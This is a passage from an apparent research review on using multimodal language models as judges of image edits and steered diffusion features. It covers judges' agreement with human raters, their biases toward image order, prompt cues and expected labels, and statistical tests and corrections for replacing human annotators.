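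Alimohammadi and colleagues ran the same prompt with three judges, which differed most on images that had barely changed. Edit Transfer, one of the rival systems, often produced such images. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 each detected about 18 per cent of the wanted edits in its output, whereas Gemma 3 detected 62 per cent. All three judges still gave *SIA* the highest scores for wanted edits. A judge's ranking of features may therefore be more trustworthy than its estimate of how often one feature works, especially at low steering strengths.

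Averaging the scores can also give a useless feature a fairly high score. In a separate test with a similar protocol, an unchanged photograph scored 10 out of 10 for avoiding unwanted edits, 10 for preserving the original and 1.09 for making the wanted edits, which averages to 7.0.

### A choice between two images

A judge can compare two images without deciding how much rust deserves a score of 3. Zeng and colleagues got their concept rate from a blind comparison of steered and unsteered outputs. They first showed the judge ten worked examples on which human reviewers had agreed, with the correct answers spread evenly across the steered image, the unsteered image and "Tie". These examples show the judge how large a difference has to be before people stop calling it a tie. They also told the judge to consider only the concept and ignore style and quality, because a broken image can still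 clearly show the concept.

A judge may favour whichever image comes first or second. Zeng and colleagues randomise the order, which stops such a preference from helping steered images on average but leaves individual answers unreliable. *VLIC* (2025), a project on image compression, runs every comparison in both orders. The judge sees an original and two compressed versions, describes each one and its flaws, and gives a number from −5 to 5 for which is closer to the original. If $r_{A,0}$ and $r_{A,1}$ are the ratings in favour of version A in the two orders, the result is

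$$r_A = \text{sign}(r_{A,0} + r_{A,1})$$

For "rust", the two candidates could be an image steered with the feature and one steered with a control direction. A judge that always prefers the second image by 2 points rates a candidate −2 when it is shown first and +2 when it is shown second, so the two ratings cancel out. The researchers then add up the results over several random seeds.

### A checklist of questions

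A checklist splits the judgement into smaller questions, so researchers can see where an image failed. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), which concerns images generated from prompts, gives the judge a checklist for each prompt and a rubric for the prompt's category. A checklist for the "rust" feature might cover whether the metal is pitted, whether paint is flaking, whether the grass has changed colour and whether the gate has kept its shape.

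Researchers still have to combine the answers. Suppose an edit must pass all four questions, and the judge wrongly fails 10 per cent of good edits on each one. If the errors are independent, about 34 per cent of good edits will fail ($1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$).

Grebe and colleagues compared a single prompt covering their four conditions with a separate call for each. Gemini's agreement with people was almost the same either way, at 87.0 per cent with the single prompt (kappa 0.60) and 88.7 per cent with separate questions (kappa 0.59). Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement fell from 71.9 per cent with the single prompt to 56.5 per cent with separate questions. Accumulated false alarms could explain the drop, but so could the lack of the two scene descriptions, which only the single prompt included.

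### Agreement with people

Two more projects provide figures on instructed edits. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) tested editing models on 100 marketing and design tasks, such as adding a handle to a mug. *ACE-LoRA* (2026) is about training one model on a series of editing tasks. The table compares judges with people in five projects, and its last column gives the agreement between pairs of people.

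| Project | Question | Sample | Judge and people | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe and colleagues | Did the edit succeed? | 300 outputs, 5 raters | Gemini: 87.0%, kappa 0.60 | 82.1% |
| | | 285 of these outputs | Qwen: 71.9%, kappa 0.37 | |
| Chan and Allen | Did the edit succeed? | 100 tasks, 10 outputs per editing model, 5 raters | Gemini: roughly 80% | – |
| *ACE-LoRA* | Which edit is better? | 90 edits | 83.0% | – |
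| *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* | How good is the image? | 500 images with prompts | Gemini: rank correlation 0.87 | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | Which output shows more of the concept? | 320 steered pairs, 3 reviewers | Gemini: kappa 0.62 | – |

In *VETO*, Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 87.0 per cent of outputs, while the 82.1 per cent for people is the agreement between pairs of raters. A majority is less noisy than one person's answer, so it is easier to match. When five raters split four to one, only 60 per cent of pairs agree, but 80 per cent of the raters are in the majority. When they split three to two, the figures are 40 and 60 per cent. The pairwise figure implies that the average rater matched the majority on between 88 and 91 per cent of outputs. This range is slightly too high for a fair comparison with Gemini, because each rater's own vote counts towards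 the majority. Gemini was therefore about as good as one person on this task, but not better.

The *VETO* results also depended heavily on the editing model, so a judge that works well on one model's outputs may work badly on another's. Qwen agreed with the majority on 81.9 per cent of outputs from FLUX.2 (kappa 0.58) but on only 61.7 per cent of those from FIBO-Edit (kappa 0.20).

As with the two "rust" raters, agreement and kappa differ widely when most answers are the same. Gemini agreed with the majority on 96.7 per cent of 30 FLUX.2 edits of photographs with the protective noise, but kappa was zero. Nearly all of these edits failed, so a judge that always answered "no" would have done about as well. On FLUX.2 edits of unprotected photographs, most of which succeeded, Gemini's agreement was 70.0 per cent and kappa was 0.18. People also found these edits harder to judge, with pairwise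 agreement of 75.3 per cent.

In a larger study, Grebe and colleagues had each of 9,000 outputs rated by one person. People and Gemini ranked the protection methods almost identically, but sometimes gave them very different success rates. For one method on FIBO-Edit, people accepted 73.3 per cent of 300 edits and Gemini accepted 50.0 per cent. Gemini may have been stricter because it also had the two scene descriptions, which people did not see.

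Chan and Allen's judge was also stricter than people, often failing edits for subtle changes that people found acceptable. Their paper gives no kappa, but people passed just over half of all outputs, so chance agreement is close to 50 per cent whatever the judge's own pass rate. If the check covered all the outputs, 80 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. For steering, this strictness could help detect off-target changes, but it would make them look more common than people would report.

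A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between the things a judge rates. Liu, Weingord and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation*, name coarse granularity as one reason image editing is hard to evaluate. *ACE-LoRA* separately evaluates whether an edit follows its instruction and whether the result looks natural. Averaged over six tasks, the judge and people ranked pairs of edits in the same order 82.4 per cent of the time for instruction following and 84.8 per cent for naturalness. In one task, however, the figures were 91.9 and 56.3 per cent, and in another they were 66.7 and 88.9 per cent. With only 15 edits per task, some of this variation is noise. But a judge that reliably detects rust may still be poor at detecting that a picture looks unnatural, so researchers need to check the two abilities separately.

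*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between the judge's scores and people's, so the judge put images in roughly the same order as people did but may not have given each image the same score. Agreement was highest for prompts about objects and weaker for images containing text, where single letters and fine layout matter.

Yamamoto and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that they agreed in over 90 per cent of cases on whether answers about generated images were correct. Their result therefore doesn't depend on one model's preferences, but both judges could make the same mistakes.

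### Evidence from judges of text

The largest study of judges concerns text, not images. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models on three collections of tasks and gathered about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two answers or declared a tie, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 84.9 per cent and a kappa of 0.51.

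Chance explains only part of this gap. With two equally common answers, 84.9 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. This matters for steering, where a tie means that the feature had no clear effect. A judge can fail to recognise a tie even if it is good at picking the rustier image when the difference is obvious.

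The models' rankings also changed between collections. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer. The top-ranked judge on an existing benchmark may therefore not be the best one for steered images.

Consistency was weak evidence of a judge's quality. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for giving the same answers when the test was repeated. But when the researchers showed them every pair in both orders, the first position's share of wins differed from an even split by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

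### From instructed edits to steered features

Direct evidence on steered images is scarce. The kappa of 0.62 from Zeng and colleagues pools images and texts, so it could reflect a kappa of about 0.75 on texts and about 0.5 on images. The 20 pairs of images per concept are too few to show whether the judge was reliable for any one concept. The researchers don't report how well the three reviewers agreed with each other, so we don't know how much better a judge could have done.

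Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, come closer to testing a judge on labelled features. They trained *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input, and scaled the resulting features up or down in FLUX.1. In ten experiments, annotators compared same-seed images with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which, and answered one question by choosing from a fixed list of options. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, with pairwise kappas between 0.71 and 0.80.

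A vision-language model then also labelled the images from all ten experiments. Five of these experiments had only one annotator each, so we can't tell from them whether the model disagreed with people more than people disagree with one another. The researchers also repeated some of the experiments on two other generators, with the model as the only rater. Qwen's accuracy varied greatly between editing models in *VETO*, so even good agreement with people on FLUX.1 might not carry over to those generators.

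Judges will probably do worse on steered features than on instructed edits. An editing model is meant to make the requested change obvious, whereas a feature may add only a little rust to a hinge. Zeng and colleagues' judge had to answer "Tie" for such faint differences, so it would miss effects that people could detect in a forced choice.

Steering can also produce changes that nobody would request, such as the French-looking nonsense writing that Zeng and colleagues noticed. An edit instruction specifies exactly what the judge should look for, but a feature's label may be wrong, and its true effect may have no short name. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a judge to name the effects of features in a language model. For each feature, the judge read 72 steered texts and 36 unsteered ones, described the most coherent change and marked the texts that showed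 it. The researchers kept a feature only if the judge had marked at least 10 of the 12 texts in two or more groups, and then wrote the final label themselves. A similar method could suggest labels for image features, but success at answering "is there more rust?" would not show that a judge is good at this more open task.

Finally, strong steering can damage the image. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, image quality declined gradually as strength increased. At 60 per cent of the maximum strength, quality had fallen to about 90 per cent of the unsteered level, while the concept rate had already passed 90 per cent of its peak. How a judge should treat damage depends on its instructions. A blurred gate that is clearly rusty would fail the *VETO* rubric, which counts any major defect as a failure, but it would win the comparison used by Zeng and colleagues, who told the judge to ignore quality.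 An agreement figure for one of these prompts therefore can't validate the other, even with the same judge and images.

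## What sways a judge besides the edit

A judge can agree with people on most edits and still respond to factors unrelated to the edit, such as the order of the images or a prompt that implies a particular answer. These influences matter more for steering than for instructed edits because the changes from steering are often faint and the prompt may contain the label that researchers want to test.

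### The logic of a bias test

Suppose a judge gives an image of a gate, steered to look rusty, 6 out of 10 for rust. The researchers then add a sentence to the prompt claiming that other reviewers admired the picture, and the score rises to 7. The image is the same, so the sentence may have swayed the judge. But the judge's scores can also vary slightly from run to run. And if the researchers had altered the image instead of the prompt, they might have changed the edit itself, as when a brightness filter makes rust look like orange paint. Researchers have to rule out both explanations before concluding that the judge is biased.

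Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a judge could pass such a test by never changing its verdict. They therefore measure two probabilities:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{irrelevant change}) \qquad R = P(\text{new verdict} \mid \text{relevant change})$$

The study's seven judges were language models that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. A relevant change might widen a claim from one basin to all basins. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of irrelevant changes, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of relevant ones. A judge of the "rust" feature should also respond to relevant changes, giving a lower score when someone removes the rust from the gate in an image editor.

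### Thirteen irrelevant cues

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* presents EditJudgeBias, a benchmark that applies this kind of test to judges of instructed edits. The researchers took 1,196 edits from five existing benchmarks and used 13 cues that should not affect a verdict:

| Where the cue enters | Cues |
|---|---|
| Display | Swapping the order of two images |
| Prompt | Praise from other reviewers; the name of the editing model |
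| Pixels | Saturation; brightness; a warm filter; a black border; a watermark; a band of text |
| Edited content | A red box around the edit; a magnified inset; a caption repeating the instruction; an unrelated sticker |

Five judges rated edits with and without the cues. Each gave scores from 1 to 10 for how well the edit followed the instruction, how good it looked, and how well it preserved other details. Four were the general-purpose models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 Plus. The fifth was VIEScore, an older set of judging instructions run on GPT-4o.

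To check that the cues left the edit intact, the researchers asked three vision-language models whether each cue had changed the edit's quality or meaning. They also tested whether these models could detect real damage, by partly or fully undoing edits and by blurring the edited area. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected undone edits more often when more of the edit was undone. GPT-4o mini usually detected blur but hardly ever detected an undone edit, even when the edit was fully undone. The check on whether an image still followed its instruction therefore relied mostly on Gemini, which was also one of the five judges.

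People checked 30 examples of each of the ten cues that alter the image. They answered "no", "slightly" or "yes" when asked whether the cue had changed how well the edit did its task, and only "yes" counted as a failure. For five of the cues, the researchers hid which cue was which and mixed in images they had only re-saved. None of these five had significantly more failures than the re-saved images. The magnified inset did worst, with 2 failures in 30, or 11 if "slightly" also counts, so the researchers left it out of their totals.

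These checks cover only the requested edit. The annotators were told to ignore stickers and other additions, whereas the judges also rated appearance and the preservation of details. The researchers acknowledge that a judge may be right to lower those two ratings for a sticker. A lower rating for instruction-following is harder to justify, since the sticker was always outside the edited area. Yet that rating also fell, by 0.63 to 1.04 points depending on the judge.

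### Separating bias from noise

The researchers measured each judge's own noise in two ways. They re-saved images as high-quality JPEGs, which changes nothing visible, and they had each judge rate 200 unaltered edits a second time. The table shows the average absolute change in the instruction-following rating. The last two rows are the *noise floors*, the levels that a cue had to exceed.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 Plus | VIEScore |
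|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise from other reviewers | 0.82 | 1.85 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Sticker | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Band of text | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Brightness | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Saturation | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Floor: re-saved image | 0.62 | 1.75 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Floor: repeated query | 0.92 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

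To set each floor, the researchers resampled the noise 2,000 times, averaged each sample, and took the 20th percentile of the averages. A cue counted as exceeding the noise if the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval was above both floors. This is a lenient rule, because 80 per cent of the averages for pure noise are above the floor too. The lower end of a cue's interval is 1.96 standard errors below its average, while the floor is about 0.84 standard errors below the noise average. A cue therefore passes if its average exceeds the noise average by just 1.12 standard errors. If the samples are independent and equally precise, a cue with no effect beyond noise would clear one floor with probability

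$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.12}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.21$$

Having to clear both floors makes false alarms less common, but a result just above the line is still weak evidence.

Excluding the inset, each rating had 55 combinations of cue and judge. About half exceeded both floors for following the instruction, 34 did for appearance and 32 did for preserving details. These totals depend on the lenient rule, but the largest effects do not. With Kimi, for example, the sticker changed the rating by about four times the higher floor. The sticker covered at most 4 per cent of the picture, yet it changed every rating by every judge more than any pixel cue did, including those that altered the whole image.

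Gemini's scores were so noisy that the method could hardly detect a cue's effect on them. Re-saving an image changed its rating by about 1.75 points, more than twice as much as brightening the image did. Changes in the images alone are unlikely to explain this, so Gemini's scoring may have varied between runs. The researchers used the models through a service that did not reveal their exact versions.

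The direction of the changes gives clearer evidence, because random rises and falls tend to cancel out. Telling each judge that "previous reviewers rated this edit very highly" raised all three ratings from all five judges, by an average of 0.21 to 0.69 points. Gemini's ratings rose too, even where the change was within the noise.

Cues can also make a judge agree less with people. Of 34 significant changes in the correlation between judges' and people's ratings, 33 were decreases. When the researchers tested four cues on two benchmarks and corrected for picking out the most extreme result, only the red box reliably reduced agreement, lowering the correlation by 0.09 on average. Anyone who draws a box around the gate to help a judge find the rust should therefore check that it helps.

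A cue that shifts scores only a little can distort a comparison. On a benchmark of 17 editing models, adding the band of text to one model's images at a time changed that model's rank by 1.5 to 3.6 places on average, depending on the judge. On a benchmark of eight models, the average change was less than one place. A feature that leaves a small visible artefact could similarly rank below a rival for reasons unrelated to rust.

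### Swapping the order of two images

When judges compared two edits, the order of the images often affected their choices more than chance variation did. Qwen3.5 Plus reversed 60.9 per cent of its choices when the researchers swapped the images, compared with 10.5 per cent when they repeated the same query. Qwen3-VL-32B reversed 45.5 per cent after a swap but only 1.2 per cent on repetition. As with judges of text, consistent answers to a repeated query do not rule out a preference for one position.

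A judge that gives stable scores is not necessarily consistent when it compares images. Gemini had the best swap result, giving the same verdict after a swap about 90 per cent of the time, but its scores were the noisiest. Kimi's scores were the most stable, but it came third on swaps.

A common remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. The table shows how this changed the share of pairs with a verdict and how often those verdicts matched people's preferences.

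| Judge | Pairs with a verdict: one order | Both orders | Matching people: one order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 76.7% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 79.4% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 98.1% | 31.1% | 49.9% | 36.7% |
| VIEScore | 94.3% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 82.7% |

Accuracy rose for four judges, but the method discards pairs rather than correcting verdicts. The discarded pairs are probably harder, so accuracy would rise even if showing the judges both orders improved none of their verdicts. Qwen's accuracy fell to 36.7 per cent, so its most consistent choices were usually the edits people had rejected.

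Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with image order is risky in a steering test, because verdicts tend to depend on order when the effect is faint. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of images, each with one image steered with the "rust" feature and one steered with a control direction. It picks the "rust" image in both orders for 50 pairs, picks the control image in both orders for 10, and changes its answer for the other 40. Dropping those 40 gives the feature a success rate of 83 per cent, although the judge consistently picked the "rust" image in only half of the original pairs. As with ties, researchers should report all three counts.

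### Expectations about what an image contains

For feature labels, a judge's most worrying bias is towards what the prompt's wording or general knowledge would suggest. People have a similar weakness, as some participants in *HIVE* showed by accepting wrong predictions.

Vo, Dang and colleagues gave an early demonstration for vision-language models in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025). They altered images of familiar things, such as a puma given a fifth leg or an Adidas logo given a fourth stripe, and asked five leading models of the time to count the legs or stripes. The models were always right about the originals but averaged 17 per cent accuracy on the altered images. On animals' legs they scored 2 per cent, while people who saw the altered animals for two seconds scored 94 per cent. The models also failed to detect changes when they could compare images side by side.

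A model can miscount legs even when its image encoder has captured the number. In one small model, a simple classifier reading the image encoder's output could tell four-legged from five-legged animals with 95 per cent accuracy. The full model, which passes the same output to a language model, scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for nearly all the five-legged animals. Writing the subject's name above the picture reduced the five leading models' counting accuracy by a further 4.5 points on average, which is a reason to hide labels from a judge.

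The problem persisted in more recent models. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 118 photographs, both in their original form and with an expected part removed, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser. The models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They correctly reported the part as visible 93 to 98 per cent of the time on the originals, but answered "not visible" only 44 to 75 per cent of the time on the edited versions.

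The models differed in how confident their wrong answers were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, but it answered "hard to see" for 40 per cent of the edited photographs and "clearly visible" for only 16 per cent. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher but called the missing part "clearly visible" in 52 per cent of them. The collection is small and hand-picked, so it shows that the error exists but not how common it is.

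Guo and colleagues also tested whether correct information could change the models' answers. They gave each model a simulated result from an object detector that had not found the missing part. When the result came after the model's first answer, Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48 to 74 per cent correct, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 44 to 48. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 82 per cent. Because this experiment measures resistance to correction, it does not show how easily a misleading suggestion would sway a model that had answered correctly.

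Letting models crop and enlarge the images made little difference. In one case, a model's own crop clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that it had cropped it out. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. A judge of steered images could similarly report nonexistent rust on an old gate because old gates are usually rusty. The removal test, in which researchers subtract the "rust" direction from a corroded gate, is especially prone to this error because the judge has to notice that something expected is gone.

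### Words in the prompt

A judge may rely on the text it reads over the image, even when it recognises what the image shows. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked small models to fill in a missing word, such as the sport that some women are playing on a beach. The sentence alone suggests volleyball, but the picture shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball. When a model kept its wrong, text-based answer after seeing the picture, it still correctly answered "yes" to 74 to 89 per cent of questions about who was doing what, but it correctly rejected only 16 to 30 per cent of false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball. A judge that recognises brown metal may similarly fail to reject the label "rust", so researchers also need to ask about other labels.

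Some judges barely use the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two written answers about an image. Removing the image reduced GPT-4o's agreement with people only from 66.5 to 65.5 per cent on one benchmark. Across six models and two benchmarks, the loss was never much more than four points, and two models did slightly better without the image on one benchmark.

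The judges relied instead on how informative the answers were. Zou and colleagues define *informativeness bias* as the judge's accuracy when the more informative answer is the one people prefer, minus its accuracy when it isn't. For GPT-4o this was

$$85.3 - 26.3 = 59.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

The bias remained large when the two answers were about equally long, so a preference for long answers doesn't fully explain it. One weakness of the study is that GPT-4o itself rated which answer was more informative. The task also differs from judging edits, where the judge compares images. The closest parallel in steering is a judge that chooses between written accounts of a change. It might pick "reddish corrosion spreading from the hinges" over "the gate is browner", even when the shorter account is the accurate one.

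A fabricated opinion can sway a judge even more than extra detail. In its pairwise tests, EditJudgeBias told judges that 90 per cent of people preferred one of the two edits. When the claim favoured the edit that people had rejected, judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 points. When it favoured the edit that people had preferred, agreement rose by 4 to 26 points, although the judges were no better at seeing the difference. A correct feature label in the prompt could inflate agreement in the same way, and researchers might then trust the judge with a feature whose label is wrong.

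### How text and image evidence combine

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a formula for when words win. They gave four small models 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. They then blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to weaken each kind of evidence separately. Their model of the result is

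$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of choosing the answer in the text over the answer in the image, so a positive value means the text's answer is more likely. $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when given neither. The researchers measured these three terms by asking the question with only the text, only the image, or neither. They then fit the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ to the model's answers.

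Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict the models' answers when both sources were degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation for three models and 69 per cent for the fourth. A rule that followed whichever source was more convincing did much worse, so the models were blending the evidence. Two of the models gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as images. They could still choose the text's answer because the passages stated it outright, which made them stronger evidence than images the models had to interpret.

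The same formula suggests how a label might affect a judge of steered images. Suppose a gate has turned brown without corroding, and the image favours "brown paint" over "rust" with $e_V = -1.5$. The label in the prompt favours "rust" with $e_T = 3$. If the judge gives text 0.6 times the weight of the image and has no prior preference, then

$$s = 0.6 \times 3 - 1.5 = 0.3$$

which is a 57 per cent probability of choosing "rust". Without the label, $s$ would be −1.5 and the probability only 18 per cent. At a lower steering strength, where the image is less clear and $e_V$ is only −0.5, the label would raise the probability of "rust" from 38 to 79 per cent. Labels should therefore do most harm where the visual effect is faint. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used passages that asserted an answer and did not test judges of edits.

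### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies for these biases have been tested, though not on steered features. Others follow from how the biases work but were not directly tested in these studies.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Tested on judges of edits | Twice the queries, fewer clear verdicts |
| Several model families | Tested on judges of edits; shared biases remain | A full set of queries for each model |
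| Telling the model to rely on the image | Tested on counting; small gains | Almost none |
| Correcting written answers against the image | Tested on judges of text answers | About twice the time |
| Hiding the label | Reasonable; indirect support | Less sensitive to faint effects |
| Foil labels | Reasonable | More options or queries |
| Zero-strength pairs | Reasonable | Extra pairs to judge |

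Using judges from several model families helps only when their biases differ. EditJudgeBias put the five judges' scores on a common scale and took the median. Naming the editing model or adding a caption barely changed the median, because these cues had pushed different judges in different directions. But praise from other reviewers still raised it by 0.16 standard deviations, and the sticker lowered it by 0.45. If every model associates old gates with rust, asking more models will not remove that expectation.

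Instructions alone do little. When Vo and colleagues told models not to assume anything from prior knowledge, accuracy on altered images rose by only 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Zou and colleagues had more success by having the judge correct both written answers against the image and merge them into one reference before choosing. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5 to 75.8 per cent, but its informativeness bias was still 45 points. For steering, this method could help a judge choose between written descriptions of a change, but the judge would have to correct them against both images.

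Hiding the label keeps the word "rust" from influencing the judge, but the judge's general expectations can still affect its answer. The judge must also describe the change without being told what to look for, so researchers may still need to ask a direct question to detect faint effects.

Asking a judge directly about "rust" is safer with a foil label, such as "brown paint". Researchers can ask about the same pairs twice, in separate conversations, once with each label. If the judge reports more rust in 76 per cent of pairs and more brown paint in 74 per cent, its answers give little reason to prefer "rust". Offering both labels in one question takes fewer queries, but the order of the labels must also vary.

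If a judge reports rust in 12 of 100 zero-strength pairs, where the two images are identical, its reports on steered pairs must include some false alarms. A low rate of such reports is less informative, because the judge may find identical images easy to recognise or may tend to overlook differences, as the weaker models in VDIFF-BENCH did. Researchers therefore need control directions even when the rate is low.

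The number of queries multiplies when researchers combine these remedies. Judging the 900 unrated "rust" pairs in both orders with three models takes $900 \times 2 \times 3 = 5{,}400$ queries, and a separate question about one foil label doubles that to 10,800. A pilot on 100 pairs can show which queries are most worth paying for. For example, if swapping the order hardly ever changes a verdict, researchers can judge each remaining pair once, in a random order, and spend the savings on foil labels.

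## Deciding when a judge may replace people

A judge will make some errors even with the label hidden and the image order swapped. Before using one on the 900 unrated "rust" pairs, researchers need to know whether it is about as good as one more human rater, and whether they can measure its errors well enough to correct the overall rate.

### The alternative annotator test

A judge that agrees with the majority of raters 80 per cent of the time may be good or bad, depending on how often a person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with each person in turn:

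1. Leave out one rater, say A.
2. For each item, work out what share of the other raters gave the same answer as A, and what share gave the same answer as the judge.
3. Let $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ be the proportion of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as A's, and $\rho_A$ the proportion on which A's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether $\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_A - \varepsilon$. If the result is statistically significant, the judge wins against A.
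5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ lets a judge pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, because a judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every task when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, though an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 often required 100 to 150.

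Two of their ten tasks used images. In one, six trained raters scored features of skin lesions, and two of four models passed. The models' correlations with people were all between 0.67 and 0.73, yet the number of raters they beat ranged from none to all six, so models with similar correlations can get different verdicts. All four models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. In the other task, people described abstract shapes made from puzzle pieces, and only one of the four models passed. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions of them, so newer ones may do better. But the difference between the colour and shape results is a further reason to test a judge separately on each question.

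The test can also pass a useless judge when one answer is very common. Suppose a judge answers "yes" for all 100 "rust" pairs from the agreement example, regardless of their content. It matches rater B better than rater A does on 7 pairs, worse on 5, and equally well on 88. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it wins easily against rater A, and it wins against rater B too. On the mixed set of 200, which includes zero-strength and control pairs, it matches rater B better than A does on 15 pairs and worse on 85, so it fails. Calderon and colleagues found a real case in ratings of text summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89 per cent of the time. The only model that passed also gave mostly top scores, although its overall correlation with people was just 0.12.

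### When different people rate different images

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which is often impractical in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human answers for each and calculates the human agreement $R_h$, using Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three answers with the judge's and recalculates the agreement as $R_m$. With three answers per item, the judge passes if

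$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95 per cent of the resamples. Replacing a person with the judge may therefore increase disagreement by at most a tenth.

For the 100 "rust" pairs, alpha was 0.32, so a judge could lower it to about 0.25 and still pass. If a third rater behaved like the first two, the judge that always answers "yes" would lower it to about 0.13 and fail. AltRA-Test rejects this judge because alpha corrects for chance, whereas the alternative annotator test compares raw matches.

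Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection, and whether they passed depended mainly on the collection. On one set of photographs with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. A judge has little room for error on tasks where people agree closely. On ratings of image captions, Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered agreement only from 0.87 to 0.85, but the minimum was about 0.86, and no model passed.

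Very low agreement causes the opposite problem. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of the collections where people chose between generated outputs. If raters can hardly agree on whether a steered face looks more evil, researchers should improve the question before they test a judge.

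### Why passing does not validate a label

Both tests use people's answers as the standard. On the alternative annotator test, a perfect judge always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues state that AltRA-Test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters.

If the word "rust" leads both people and the judge to call brown metal rusty, the judge will match the human answers and pass, and the researchers will repeat the mistake on 900 more pairs. The human answers can serve as a standard only if they come from a blind test with foil labels.

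### Correcting the judge's overall rate

A judge that fails these tests can still be useful if researchers know how often it errs. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real effects that it reports, and its *specificity* is the share of pairs with no real effect for which it reports none. An effect counts as real if people report it when answering blind. Researchers estimate both measures from a *calibration set* of pairs that both people and the judge have rated.

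If $\theta$ is the true rate, the judge's reports consist of real effects that it detects and false alarms:

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. Suppose that a judge reports rust in 70 per cent of the 1,000 matched pairs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60:

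$$\theta = \frac{0.70 + 0.60 - 1}{0.90 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.60$$

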